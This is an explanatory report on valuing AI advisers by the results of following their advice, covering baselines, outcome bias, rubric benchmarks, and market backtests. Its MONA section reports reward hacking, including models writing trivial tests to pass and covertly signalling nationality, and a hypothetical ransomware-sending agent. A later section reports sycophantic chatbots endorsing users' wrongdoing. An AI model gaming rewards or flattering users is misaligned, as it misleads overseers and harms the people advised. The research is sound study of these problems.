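# Measuring what an AI adviser is worth by the results of following its advice

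## What it means to value an adviser by results

An AI adviser is a computer system, usually a chatbot, that recommends what a person should do. It might recommend that someone with a rash see a doctor, or that a saver move money out of a single company's shares. People can grade such a system by scoring how good its advice looks or by finding out how things went for those who followed it. This report is about the second method. It takes more work than it seems to, because a result means little until one knows how the same person would have fared without the adviser.

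Taking advice from a chatbot is now common. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Estimates for financial advice differ. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp, for Gallup) reports that 18% of the Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had tried an AI tool. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of respondents had asked AI for financial advice. Differences in wording and sample probably explain much of that gap.

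In the Pew survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful. This is hard to interpret, because someone whose cough cleared up after following a chatbot's advice to wait has reason to be pleased, even though the cough might have cleared up without the advice.

### Turning advice into something to score

To score advice by results, an evaluator has to write down four things for each decision:

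- the situation, meaning what the person and the adviser knew at the time
- the recommended action, in terms specific enough that two readers would do the same thing ("keep an eye on it" fails this test)
- the baseline action, which is what the person would have done without the adviser, or a simple rule they could have used
- the outcome, measured on a date that the evaluator chose beforehand, since otherwise it is tempting to stop the clock at a flattering moment

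The value of following the adviser is then the average, over all the decisions, of the outcome under the advice minus the outcome under the baseline:

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(aᵢ) − Yᵢ(bᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of decisions, aᵢ is the action the adviser recommended in decision i, bᵢ is the baseline action, and Yᵢ is the outcome each action would lead to, measured in dollars, days of illness avoided, or whatever else the person cares about. If V is positive, followers did better than the baseline by V per decision.

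Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about four household faults. Calling a repairer costs $200 and fixes the fault. Waiting costs nothing if the fault is harmless and $2,000 if it is serious. Without the chatbot, the homeowner always calls a repairer, so that is the baseline. The outcome is how much each fault has cost after 90 days.

| Fault | Chatbot's advice | What it turned out to be | Outcome under advice | Outcome under baseline | Difference |
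|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy boiler | Wait | Harmless | $0 | −$200 | +$200 |
| Tripping fuse | Call | Serious | −$200 | −$200 | $0 |
| Ceiling stain | Wait | Harmless | $0 | −$200 | +$200 |
| Slow leak | Wait | Serious | −$2,000 | −$200 | −$1,800 |
| **Average** | | | −$550 | −$200 | **−$350** |

The chatbot picked the better action three times out of four, while always calling was right only twice. But following the chatbot left the homeowner worse off than always calling by an average of $350 per fault, because its good advice saved two call-outs, worth $400 together, and its one mistake cost $1,800.

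The result depends heavily on who is asking. If a neglected leak did $500 of damage instead of $2,000, the chatbot would be right just as often, but V would be +$25. The break-even point is $600 of damage. If the damage stayed at $2,000 but the same advice went to a neighbour who never calls anyone, the advice would be worth +$450, because the neighbour's habit costs $1,000 per fault on average.

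V also measures results for someone who follows every recommendation, which real people don't do. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) therefore adds a yes-or-no term for whether the person accepts each recommendation. That term can matter more than the advice. A homeowner who distrusted only the answer about the leak and called a plumber anyway would have finished $100 per fault ahead.

### Accuracy, judged quality and value

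Meteorologists distinguished the accuracy of a forecast from its value long before chatbots existed. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness in a forecast: whether it matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches the weather that follows, and whether anyone who uses it is better off. A forecast can easily have one of the last two without the other. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost never useful even though it is almost always correct. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, give the opposite case, a forecaster who is always wrong, so that a sensible user could do very well by preparing for the reverse of each forecast.

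Doswell and Brooks attribute much of the difficulty to the cost/loss ratio, which is the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss if it happens without protection. For the homeowner, it is $200 over $2,000, or 0.1. Each user has a different ratio, so no single measure of accuracy can rank forecasts correctly for all of them. A grower who can cheaply spray fruit trees against frost should accept many false alarms, but someone whose precautions cost nearly as much as the damage should not.

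A researcher, Leigh, calculated how much money an airline flying into Sydney gained by following airport weather forecasts. The airline used the forecasts to decide whether each international flight should carry extra fuel in case it had to divert. Carrying the fuel costs money, because a heavier aircraft burns more and can take less payload. But a flight without it has to divert on the way if the weather is bad. Leigh compared the airline with one that had no forecasts and would load the extra fuel on every flight. By that comparison, the forecasts were worth about A$7 million a year, and each extra percentage point of accuracy would have added more than A$1 million. Below a certain accuracy, they would have been worth nothing. Most airlines at the time loaded the extra fuel whatever the forecast, so they got no value from the same information.

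The A$7 million estimate assumes that pilots always follow the forecast and that the airline would otherwise have carried the extra fuel every time. The first assumption seems reasonable, since pilots seldom took extra fuel when the forecast was good. The second is a guess, because nobody observed what the airline would have done without the forecast.

Prediction markets show the same gap between accuracy and results with AI forecasters. In these markets people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a 50% forecast. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true chance is 60%, the market price is 50 cents and the forecaster's estimate is 90%. The forecaster is much further from the truth than the market, but still makes 10 cents per contract on average by buying contracts worth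 60 cents for 50. In another example, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the market loses money by betting on the outcome where the two disagree most. The paper also proves that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can always expect a profit with the right rule for sizing bets, provided that the bets hardly move the price, so the loss in the second example comes from how the forecaster turned its forecasts into bets.

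An adviser's forecasts can be as accurate as the market's and still lose money for someone who bets on them. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models for probabilities on 1,367 real events before the outcomes existed. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (lower is better). GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlight, scored 0.184 against the market's 0.187, which is a tie given the margins of error. Yet a simple rule that staked a dollar on each market using GPT-5's forecasts got back about 94 cents per dollar, a loss that the accuracy score alone would not have shown. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well have better accuracy and returns.

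Judged quality is a score that experts, users or another model give to advice without looking at its results. The answer about the leak could have been the clearest and most reassuring of the four. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared chatbot replies with advice from online communities and found evidence that the chatbots' advice can be of higher quality, but that doesn't show whether anyone's life went better. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did examine what people did next. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice, and then made a decision about real money. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. One experiment on donations is weak evidence about medicine or investing, and *Tailored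 to you* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Still, advice that changes none of a person's decisions has no value to them, however highly they rate it.

### The missing column

The table about the homeowner shows both the outcome of following the advice and the outcome of the baseline. In real life, we can observe only one of them, depending on whether the person follows the advice.

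One way to estimate the results of following advice is to simulate them. Taha Choukhmane and three co-authors collected prompts from 1,000 adults asking for financial advice, then used a model of jobs, incomes and markets to simulate people aged 22 to 89 who did what the AI recommended. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the researchers compared the results with what people already do without AI. According to Blumberg, almost everyone over 30 in the simulation built up a sizeable savings buffer, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 saved. This is encouraging, but it depends on how accurate the economic model is and assumes that users follow the advice for decades. Counting only savings also leaves out the spending that people give up along the way to save more.

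Advice is easier to test by results in finance than in most fields, which is a large part of why people there have done it since the 1930s and why many of the methods come from there. An investor who buys one share can look up what a different share would have earned, and a small purchase barely moves either price. Three financial terms come up often. A return is the gain or loss on an investment over a period, as a percentage of the money put in. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a fee of 50 basis points on $10,000 is $50. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what a risk-free investment would have paid, divided by volatility, which is how much the returns vary. An adviser who earns 8% a year when safe bonds pay 3%, with volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Investors also separate exposure, the part of a return that comes from holding the market or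 following a known investment style, from alpha, the part left over.

### Four views

Outside finance, and to some extent within it, people disagree about how to make up for the missing column.

Some would judge the advice itself instead of its results, because results arrive late and luck distorts them. For example, a plumber who reads an AI's answer about a leak can see the danger in it without waiting for the floor to rot.

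Some evaluators prefer a backtest, which replays past decisions. The adviser gets only the information available at the time, and the evaluator scores its advice on what followed. For example, an evaluator could use a homeowner's old repair bills. A backtest can cover thousands of decisions in an afternoon, but the outcomes may already be in a language model's training data. That risk depends on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

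People who distrust replays of past decisions, or backtests, accept only a live record of advice logged before the outcome occurs and scored afterward. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test in which AI models trade on prediction markets with real money, takes this position. It argues that developers can tune a method until it fits chance patterns in past data, and that information from after the decision date can leak into a backtest.

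The fourth view is that only a randomised trial provides convincing evidence, because even a perfect log of advice leaves out the person receiving it. The evaluator randomly assigns people to have the adviser or not, then compares the average outcomes of the two groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out such a design for settings where a human must make the final decision.

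Which of these someone finds convincing depends mostly on their answers to a few questions:

- Can a test on past decisions be fair to a model that may remember how they turned out?
- What should the advised result be compared with, given that a different baseline can turn a loss into a gain?
- How much of a good record is luck, or the result of failed firms and users dropping out of the data?
- How much of the value is lost to fees, delay, effort and mistakes when people carry the advice out?
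- Can records of what people did choose show how another choice would have gone, as the statistical methods called off-policy evaluation try to do?

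## The view that advice should be judged on its quality

People who would judge advice on its quality rather than its results point out that good decisions often turn out badly. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients and gives the rest five more years of life. If the advice was sound for a particular patient, it is still sound if that patient dies, because the surgeon had no way of knowing beforehand that this patient would be among the 8%.

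### Outcome bias

Most people find it hard to ignore the result when judging a decision. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read two versions of the case, with other cases in between. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in the other. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, even though the physician had the same information in both versions.

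Late in the experiment the researchers began asking students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven of the eight they asked said no but showed the bias anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found the effect again.

The students may have thought the physician knew more than the case described. So the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he hadn't taken it. They rated choosing the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

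The last experiment most closely resembles choosing an adviser. Students imagined another student choosing decks of cards for them both, where a red card won each of them $20. In one version, the other student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let this person decide for them, and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better choice, because leaving the unknown deck makes much more sense after it produces a black card than after a red one.

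This is a good argument against judging one decision by its outcome, but a weaker one against averaging the outcomes of many. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are informative across a series of similar decisions, or when the judge can't see what the decision maker knew. The second condition often applies to an AI adviser, because its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

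Judging advisers by results requires a long series of cases. If one adviser sends patients to operations with an 8% death rate and another sends similar patients to operations with a 16% death rate, an evaluator would need roughly 250 patients per adviser for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then about 40 of the second adviser's patients would have died, about 20 more than under the first adviser. An experienced surgeon might have spotted the problem in an afternoon by reading the recommendations.

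### How a rubric test works

A rubric turns that surgeon's reading into a score. It lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. One of the largest tests scored this way is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it, and it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Language models wrote most of the conversations.

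The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second model, GPT-4.1, grades it. The grading instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, present one criterion at a time and ask for a true-or-false answer on whether the reply meets it. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

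score = (total points of the criteria the reply meets) / (total of all the positive points on offer)

The final result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

In an invented case, a user describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for plain language, and takes away 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. A reply that asks about symptoms in plain language but never mentions an ambulance scores 10/20, or 50%, even though it could get the user killed. If it also suggests waiting, it scores 2/20, or 10%. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points on one criterion make up for failures on another. Its own benchmark gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of a case's 30 criteria.

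A rubric test can grade thousands of replies without waiting for patient outcomes, and its designers can include as many rare emergencies as they like. About a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional, an April 2026 version of HealthBench for clinical work, come from physicians who were trying to find the models' weaknesses. The designers also made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. An evaluator who relied on outcomes might wait years for enough cases like these.

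OpenAI still uses HealthBench, and its October 2026 safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, lists the test next to a newer one called MentalHealthBench. In September OpenAI had to correct the HealthBench figures it had published for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while replies written by physicians scored 43.7. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access.

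The models may now write better medical replies than doctors do, or doctors may score lower because their replies are shorter. Under the scoring rule, an extra sentence can earn points and loses them only if it meets a negative criterion, so a long reply that covers everything has an advantage over a short one that tells the patient the one thing they need to do.

### The finding that 57% of financial answers are wrong

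In September 2026, trade publications including Professional Adviser reported that AI models get most financial questions wrong (*AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, 2026). The 57% figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British firm that sells technology to financial advisers, so its customers compete with the chatbots it tested.

Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions to each of 18 models five times, producing nearly 11,000 answers. To pass, an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average. They passed 54% of the easiest questions and 12% of the hardest, which involved several interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on,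 passed 61% overall.

More than half of the answers marked wrong had left something out. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, which would be between three and four of every 100 answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3%. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), relays two examples of potentially expensive errors from the Financial Times. One was an explanation of a pension rule that could have landed the user with a £17,500 tax bill, and the other was a made-up rule that borrowers who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. An answer that left out a harmless detail was scored the same as either of these.

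In the same year, researchers at the University of Georgia assessed similar advice more favorably. They gave seven chatbots three household scenarios, changing only the person's race and gender. Some recommendations changed too, which worried the researchers, but they considered the advice sound overall (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). Their questions differed from Saturn's, and they judged whether answers were reasonable, whereas Saturn judged whether they were complete.

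Neither standard shows whether a person should follow the advice, because that depends on what they would do otherwise. In the simulation by Choukhmane and his co-authors, people who followed AI advice built up large savings. Vereckey reports, however, that the advice often failed to adjust properly when someone lost a job, and that it let investments drift from their intended mix. A strict grader might have failed much of this advice, but incomplete advice to save can still be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have no savings.

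### Training a model on results

A separate argument for judging advice on its quality concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward depends only on results, training strengthens any way of getting them, including ways that nobody would approve of. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by sending people ransomware. Similarly, a medical adviser rewarded when patients report feeling better could learn to talk them out of reporting that they feel worse.

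One response is process supervision, in which a grader scores each step of the work as well as, or instead of, the final result. This helps, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless and makes a later reward easy to get. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. The two methods train a step to maximise different things:

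- ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much this step will help later on. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it is guided towards them only by the overseer's judgement of which steps will help later. It gets no extra reward when a plan works in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

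Farquhar and colleagues tested this on programming problems. A model first wrote ten test cases, and a grader scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its training reward was high, but it did badly on good tests it never saw. With MONA, the same rewards led to a lower training reward but better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal training.

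A second experiment is even more relevant to the choice between quality and results. A model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. In one version, they based approval of the summary on whether a fixed copy of the model then made the correct decision. This brought the cheating back, as the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

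A model trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can appreciate, so it won't discover good strategies that no human understands. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

I think of it as an argument about what to train on, and it does much less to show what to measure.

Training and measurement can use different standards. In the programming experiment, the training reward was higher for the worse programs, and the researchers knew this only because they had kept a set of good tests out of training.

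### What graders like

MONA also can't stop a model from flattering its overseer within a single reply, and there is good evidence that flattery works. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or approval of what they have done. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided the poster was. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. In an example from HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

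The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot scored about one point higher on believing they were in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would pick the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to repair their relationships.

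This study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and some of those who didn't apologise may have been right not to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring results, with five studies of 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. To find out whether advice improves people's lives, researchers need to compare those who got it with those who didn't, as a UK trial of personal advice did.

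Someone who favours judging quality can reply that experts should grade the advice, not users. Graders would then no longer favour advice for telling them they were right, but a model could still please them in other ways. Developers have begun to train models on expert rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026), for example, uses rubric scores as rewards for medical models. If long replies that mention everything score well, training will produce more of them, whether or not patients benefit.

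Another possible remedy is to show graders a simulation of what the advice would lead to before they score it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal like this for reducing sycophancy, but argue against using it for future superhuman systems because it again rewards results. The choice depends on whether it seems worse for graders to fall for flattery or for a model to learn to manipulate the results.

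### Quality and value for different users

Even a grader who can't be fooled faces Murphy's problem, that the better forecast isn't always the more valuable one. Suppose protection costs C, an unprotected loss is L and the chance of the event is p. Going unprotected costs pL on average, so each user's threshold for paying for protection is the cost/loss ratio, and protection is worth paying for when p is greater than C/L.

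Suppose frost strikes an orchard on 10 nights out of 100, and running heaters costs $1,000 a night and prevents all damage. Adviser A warns of frost on eight nights and is right on seven. It gives one false alarm and misses three frosts, so it is wrong on four nights. Adviser B warns on 30 nights, including all 10 with frost, so it is wrong on 20. Most graders would prefer A. The table shows what two growers would pay in heating and damage over the 100 nights.

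| Damage from an unprotected frost | C/L | Follow A | Follow B | Never heat | Always heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $38,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $3,000 | 33% | $17,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |

The first grower should follow B, despite its 20 false alarms, because three missed frosts cost more than all the extra heating. The second grower should follow A, and would be no better off following B than never heating.

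A rubric's points amount to a guess at C/L. A rubric that gives 10 points for sending someone to hospital and takes away 5 for causing needless alarm applies the same trade-off to a patient who lives next to the hospital and one who lives three hours away. HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation, so doctors can adjust the points when a user mentions such circumstances, but users often don't.

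This matters most for cautious advice, which tends to look responsible. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models in one study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. A grader reading one of those portfolios might well have called it prudent. However, the human advisers' fees used up much of their advantage.

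### What would settle it

Measuring how closely rubric scores correlate with outcomes would mostly settle the disagreement. If the correlation is r and the relationship is roughly linear, an adviser who scores one standard deviation above average can be expected to produce outcomes r standard deviations above average. Choosing advisers by rubric would be a faster and less expensive substitute for waiting to see outcomes if r were 0.8, but only slightly better than choosing at random if r were 0.1.

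The evidence above doesn't supply that number. The Decoder reports that OpenAI checked HealthBench's automatic grader against doctors and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a useful check on the grader, but doctors can agree and still be wrong about what helps. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists qualities for its health tests such as accuracy, safety and completeness, which all describe the reply, not the patient's later health.

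A convincing study would score many advisers' replies before anyone acted on them, randomly assign people to the advisers, and compare the scores with how those people fared. It should include advisers of similar ability, because a correlation that comes from very bad models scoring badly and doing harm is little help in choosing between two good ones. Researchers would also have to repeat the study after developers had trained on the rubric, since training could raise scores without improving outcomes.

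## The view that past decisions can be replayed

A study that follows people for months tests one version of a model, and the developer may have replaced that version by the time the results arrive. A backtest avoids the wait because the outcomes already exist, and repeating it takes little more than computer time. It can include a past market crash, so researchers don't have to wait for the next one. A model released next year can also be tested on the same days as a model released today.

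### Cowles and the stock pickers

Alfred Cowles, an American businessman, closed his own market newsletter in 1931, telling subscribers that he didn't know enough to make forecasts. Two years later he published *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, which worked out what people would have earned by following the professionals. According to ETF Trends (2013), he had been collecting their recommendations since July 1927. He gathered share prices and dividends by hand for four and a half years, and compared the results with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an average of large US companies' share prices. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* gives his main results:

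| Whose choices | Period | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services, about 7,500 stock recommendations | January 1928 to July 1932 | 1.43% worse than the average stock |
| 20 fire insurance companies | 1928 to 1931 | 1.20% worse than the average stock |
| 24 publications forecasting the whole market | January 1928 to June 1932 | 4% worse than random forecasts |
| William Peter Hamilton of the *Wall Street Journal* | 1904 to 1929 | 12%, against 15.5% for the Dow |

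The insurers' purchases show how well professionals picked stocks for themselves, rather than as advisers. A few of the financial services had good records. Cowles used playing cards to make random portfolios and estimate how well someone could do by luck alone. He concluded that even the best services had probably just been lucky.

Hamilton is the clearest case of a replay, because he had died before Cowles scored him. Schuster (2003) reports in *Fifty-Fifty* that Hamilton wrote 255 columns over 26 years. Cowles scored 90 forecasts from them, of which 45 were right. Over 26 years, the gap of 3.5 percentage points a year more than doubles the final sum, since a dollar grows to about $19 at 12% and about $42 at 15.5%.

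Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, re-examined Cowles's evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. They adjusted for risk, which Cowles hadn't done, and found that Hamilton's timing had a high Sharpe ratio and positive alpha. Someone who follows a forecaster out of the market part of the time can earn less in a long boom but also has less to lose in a crash. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, note that Rhea had published a similar objection as early as 1933. I count this dispute in favour of replays because Hamilton's columns and the prices still existed, so other people could redo the test more than 60 years later and correct it.

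### Turning vague forecasts into actions

Many market forecasts are too vague to follow without some interpretation. Cowles dealt with this in a 1944 follow-up, which the French website *Bibliographie financière* reproduces. Two readers separately graded how optimistic each forecast was, and Cowles averaged their grades. He assumed that a follower would put everything in stocks after a completely optimistic forecast, half after a doubtful one, and nothing after a completely pessimistic one. If qₜ is the share of the follower's money in stocks in week t, and rₜ is the market's return that week, then:

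- the follower's money grows by a factor of 1 + qₜrₜ
- the money of someone who guesses at random grows, on average, by a factor of 1 + ½rₜ

Multiplying the weekly factors gives each person's final wealth. In Cowles's made-up example, the market returns +20%, +25%, 0%, −20% and −10% over five weeks, and the forecaster's followers hold 100%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 50% in stocks. They end up with 91 cents per dollar, while random guessing would have left them with $1.06. The forecaster was right in the first week, but followers then held no stocks during the 25% rise and only stocks during the 20% fall.

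This time Cowles studied 11 forecasters, some with records of more than 15 years. On average they beat random guessing by 0.2% a year. They made 4,712 optimistic forecasts and only 1,085 pessimistic ones, although markets were falling for more than half the period. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news, so a gloomy forecaster would struggle to stay in business. People's preference for chatbots that take their side is a similar problem.

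Later researchers with more data found much the same. In *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, Metrick examined the recommendations of 153 investment newsletters over 17 years and found no significant evidence that they could pick stocks.

### How rta-bench-1 replays a market

Hamilton's columns were already in print, so Cowles only had to score them. But a model released this year gave no advice in 2022, so an evaluator has to ask for it now, as though it were still 2022.

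Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, does this with a test called rta-bench-1. It covers trading agents, which are programs that ask a language model what to buy and sell. They trade in three stretches of the US stock market: a rise from January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The replay works as follows:

1. **Freeze the data.** Wang stored daily prices for 56 large US companies, and headlines about them with their publication times, in files that never change.
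2. **Describe the situation.** After every fifth market close, or about once a week, the software tells the model how the market is doing, what it owns, and how each stock has moved. It adds up to three headlines per stock from the previous 72 hours, but only those published before the close. If a headline has a date but no time, the software treats it as having come out at the end of that day.
3. **Collect the orders.** The model replies once with what it wants to buy and sell. It starts with $100,000, can hold at most ten stocks, and can't borrow or bet on a fall.
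4. **Fill the orders at the next day's opening price, with costs.** Each trade costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the gap between the closing and opening prices, plus a charge for moving the price. If a stock closes at $100 and opens at $101, a $10,000 purchase costs about $15 before that last charge.
5. **Play each period blind as well as with real names.** In a blind run, the software replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescales every price to start at 100. This makes it harder for a model to recognise a period that it may remember from training.
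6. **Check that nothing from the future reached the model**, then score the run.

### Headlines that come out after the close

Most of this care goes into timing, because a mistake of a few minutes can make a bad strategy look good. US stock markets normally close at 16:00 New York time. Suppose a company announces excellent profits at 16:05. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date pairs the announcement with that day's closing price, so its simulated trader buys at 16:00 on news released at 16:05. The stock opens higher the next morning, and the backtest records a profit that nobody could have made.

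Wang measured the effect with a simple rule. It buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better profits than expected or a raised outlook, and bets against the stock after the reverse. On the 2026 data:

| How the backtest handles news | Trades | Average result per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Matches news by date, trades from close to close | 444 | +32.0 basis points |
| Matches news by minute, trades from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points |

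On a $10,000 trade, that is the difference between making $32 and losing $6.70. The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103 basis points under the first method and lost an average of 8.3 under the second. The remaining trades must have lost money on average even under the first, flawed method.

Wang got the same result after sorting headlines into 22 kinds of good and bad news. Five kinds seemed to predict the next day's return when headlines were matched by date, but none did when they were matched by minute. Companies often announce their results after the market closes, so a date-matched backtest is most wrong about the most important news.

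The AI agents gained nothing from seeing the evening's headlines early, because their orders still filled at the next open, when the price already reflected the news. A backtest therefore needs to represent accurately both when the adviser learns something and what price a follower could still have got.

### Testing the test

An ordinary programming mistake can let replay software leak information from the future, so Wang built a check for it. The check takes a finished run and replays the model's recorded replies in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. What the model would have seen up to that day should stay the same. If any of it changes, later information must have leaked in. The check takes little compute because it doesn't require querying the model again.

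To test the check, Wang planted each of four kinds of leak in 12 runs, making 48 cases. One kind added the next day's return to the model's input, and another read headline times as four hours earlier than they were. The first version of the check missed 12 of the 48 leaks, all in 2026. It tested fixed days, but the agents traded only every fifth day, and in 2026 they traded on none of the fixed days. After Wang switched to days on which the agents traded, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

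Developers of other backtests who report that a replay has no leaks should also report how many planted leaks their check found. But the check can't detect information the model already has from training.

### What the agents earned

Wang ran six models through the three periods, for a total of 91 runs. The table shows each model's average return in its blind runs, along with the returns of three simple alternatives.

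| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 index | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
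| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents kept more than half of their money in cash in 2022, and anyone who does that loses less when the market falls, so the 2022 column alone doesn't show that they were good at avoiding losses. They did badly in the 2020 crash. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

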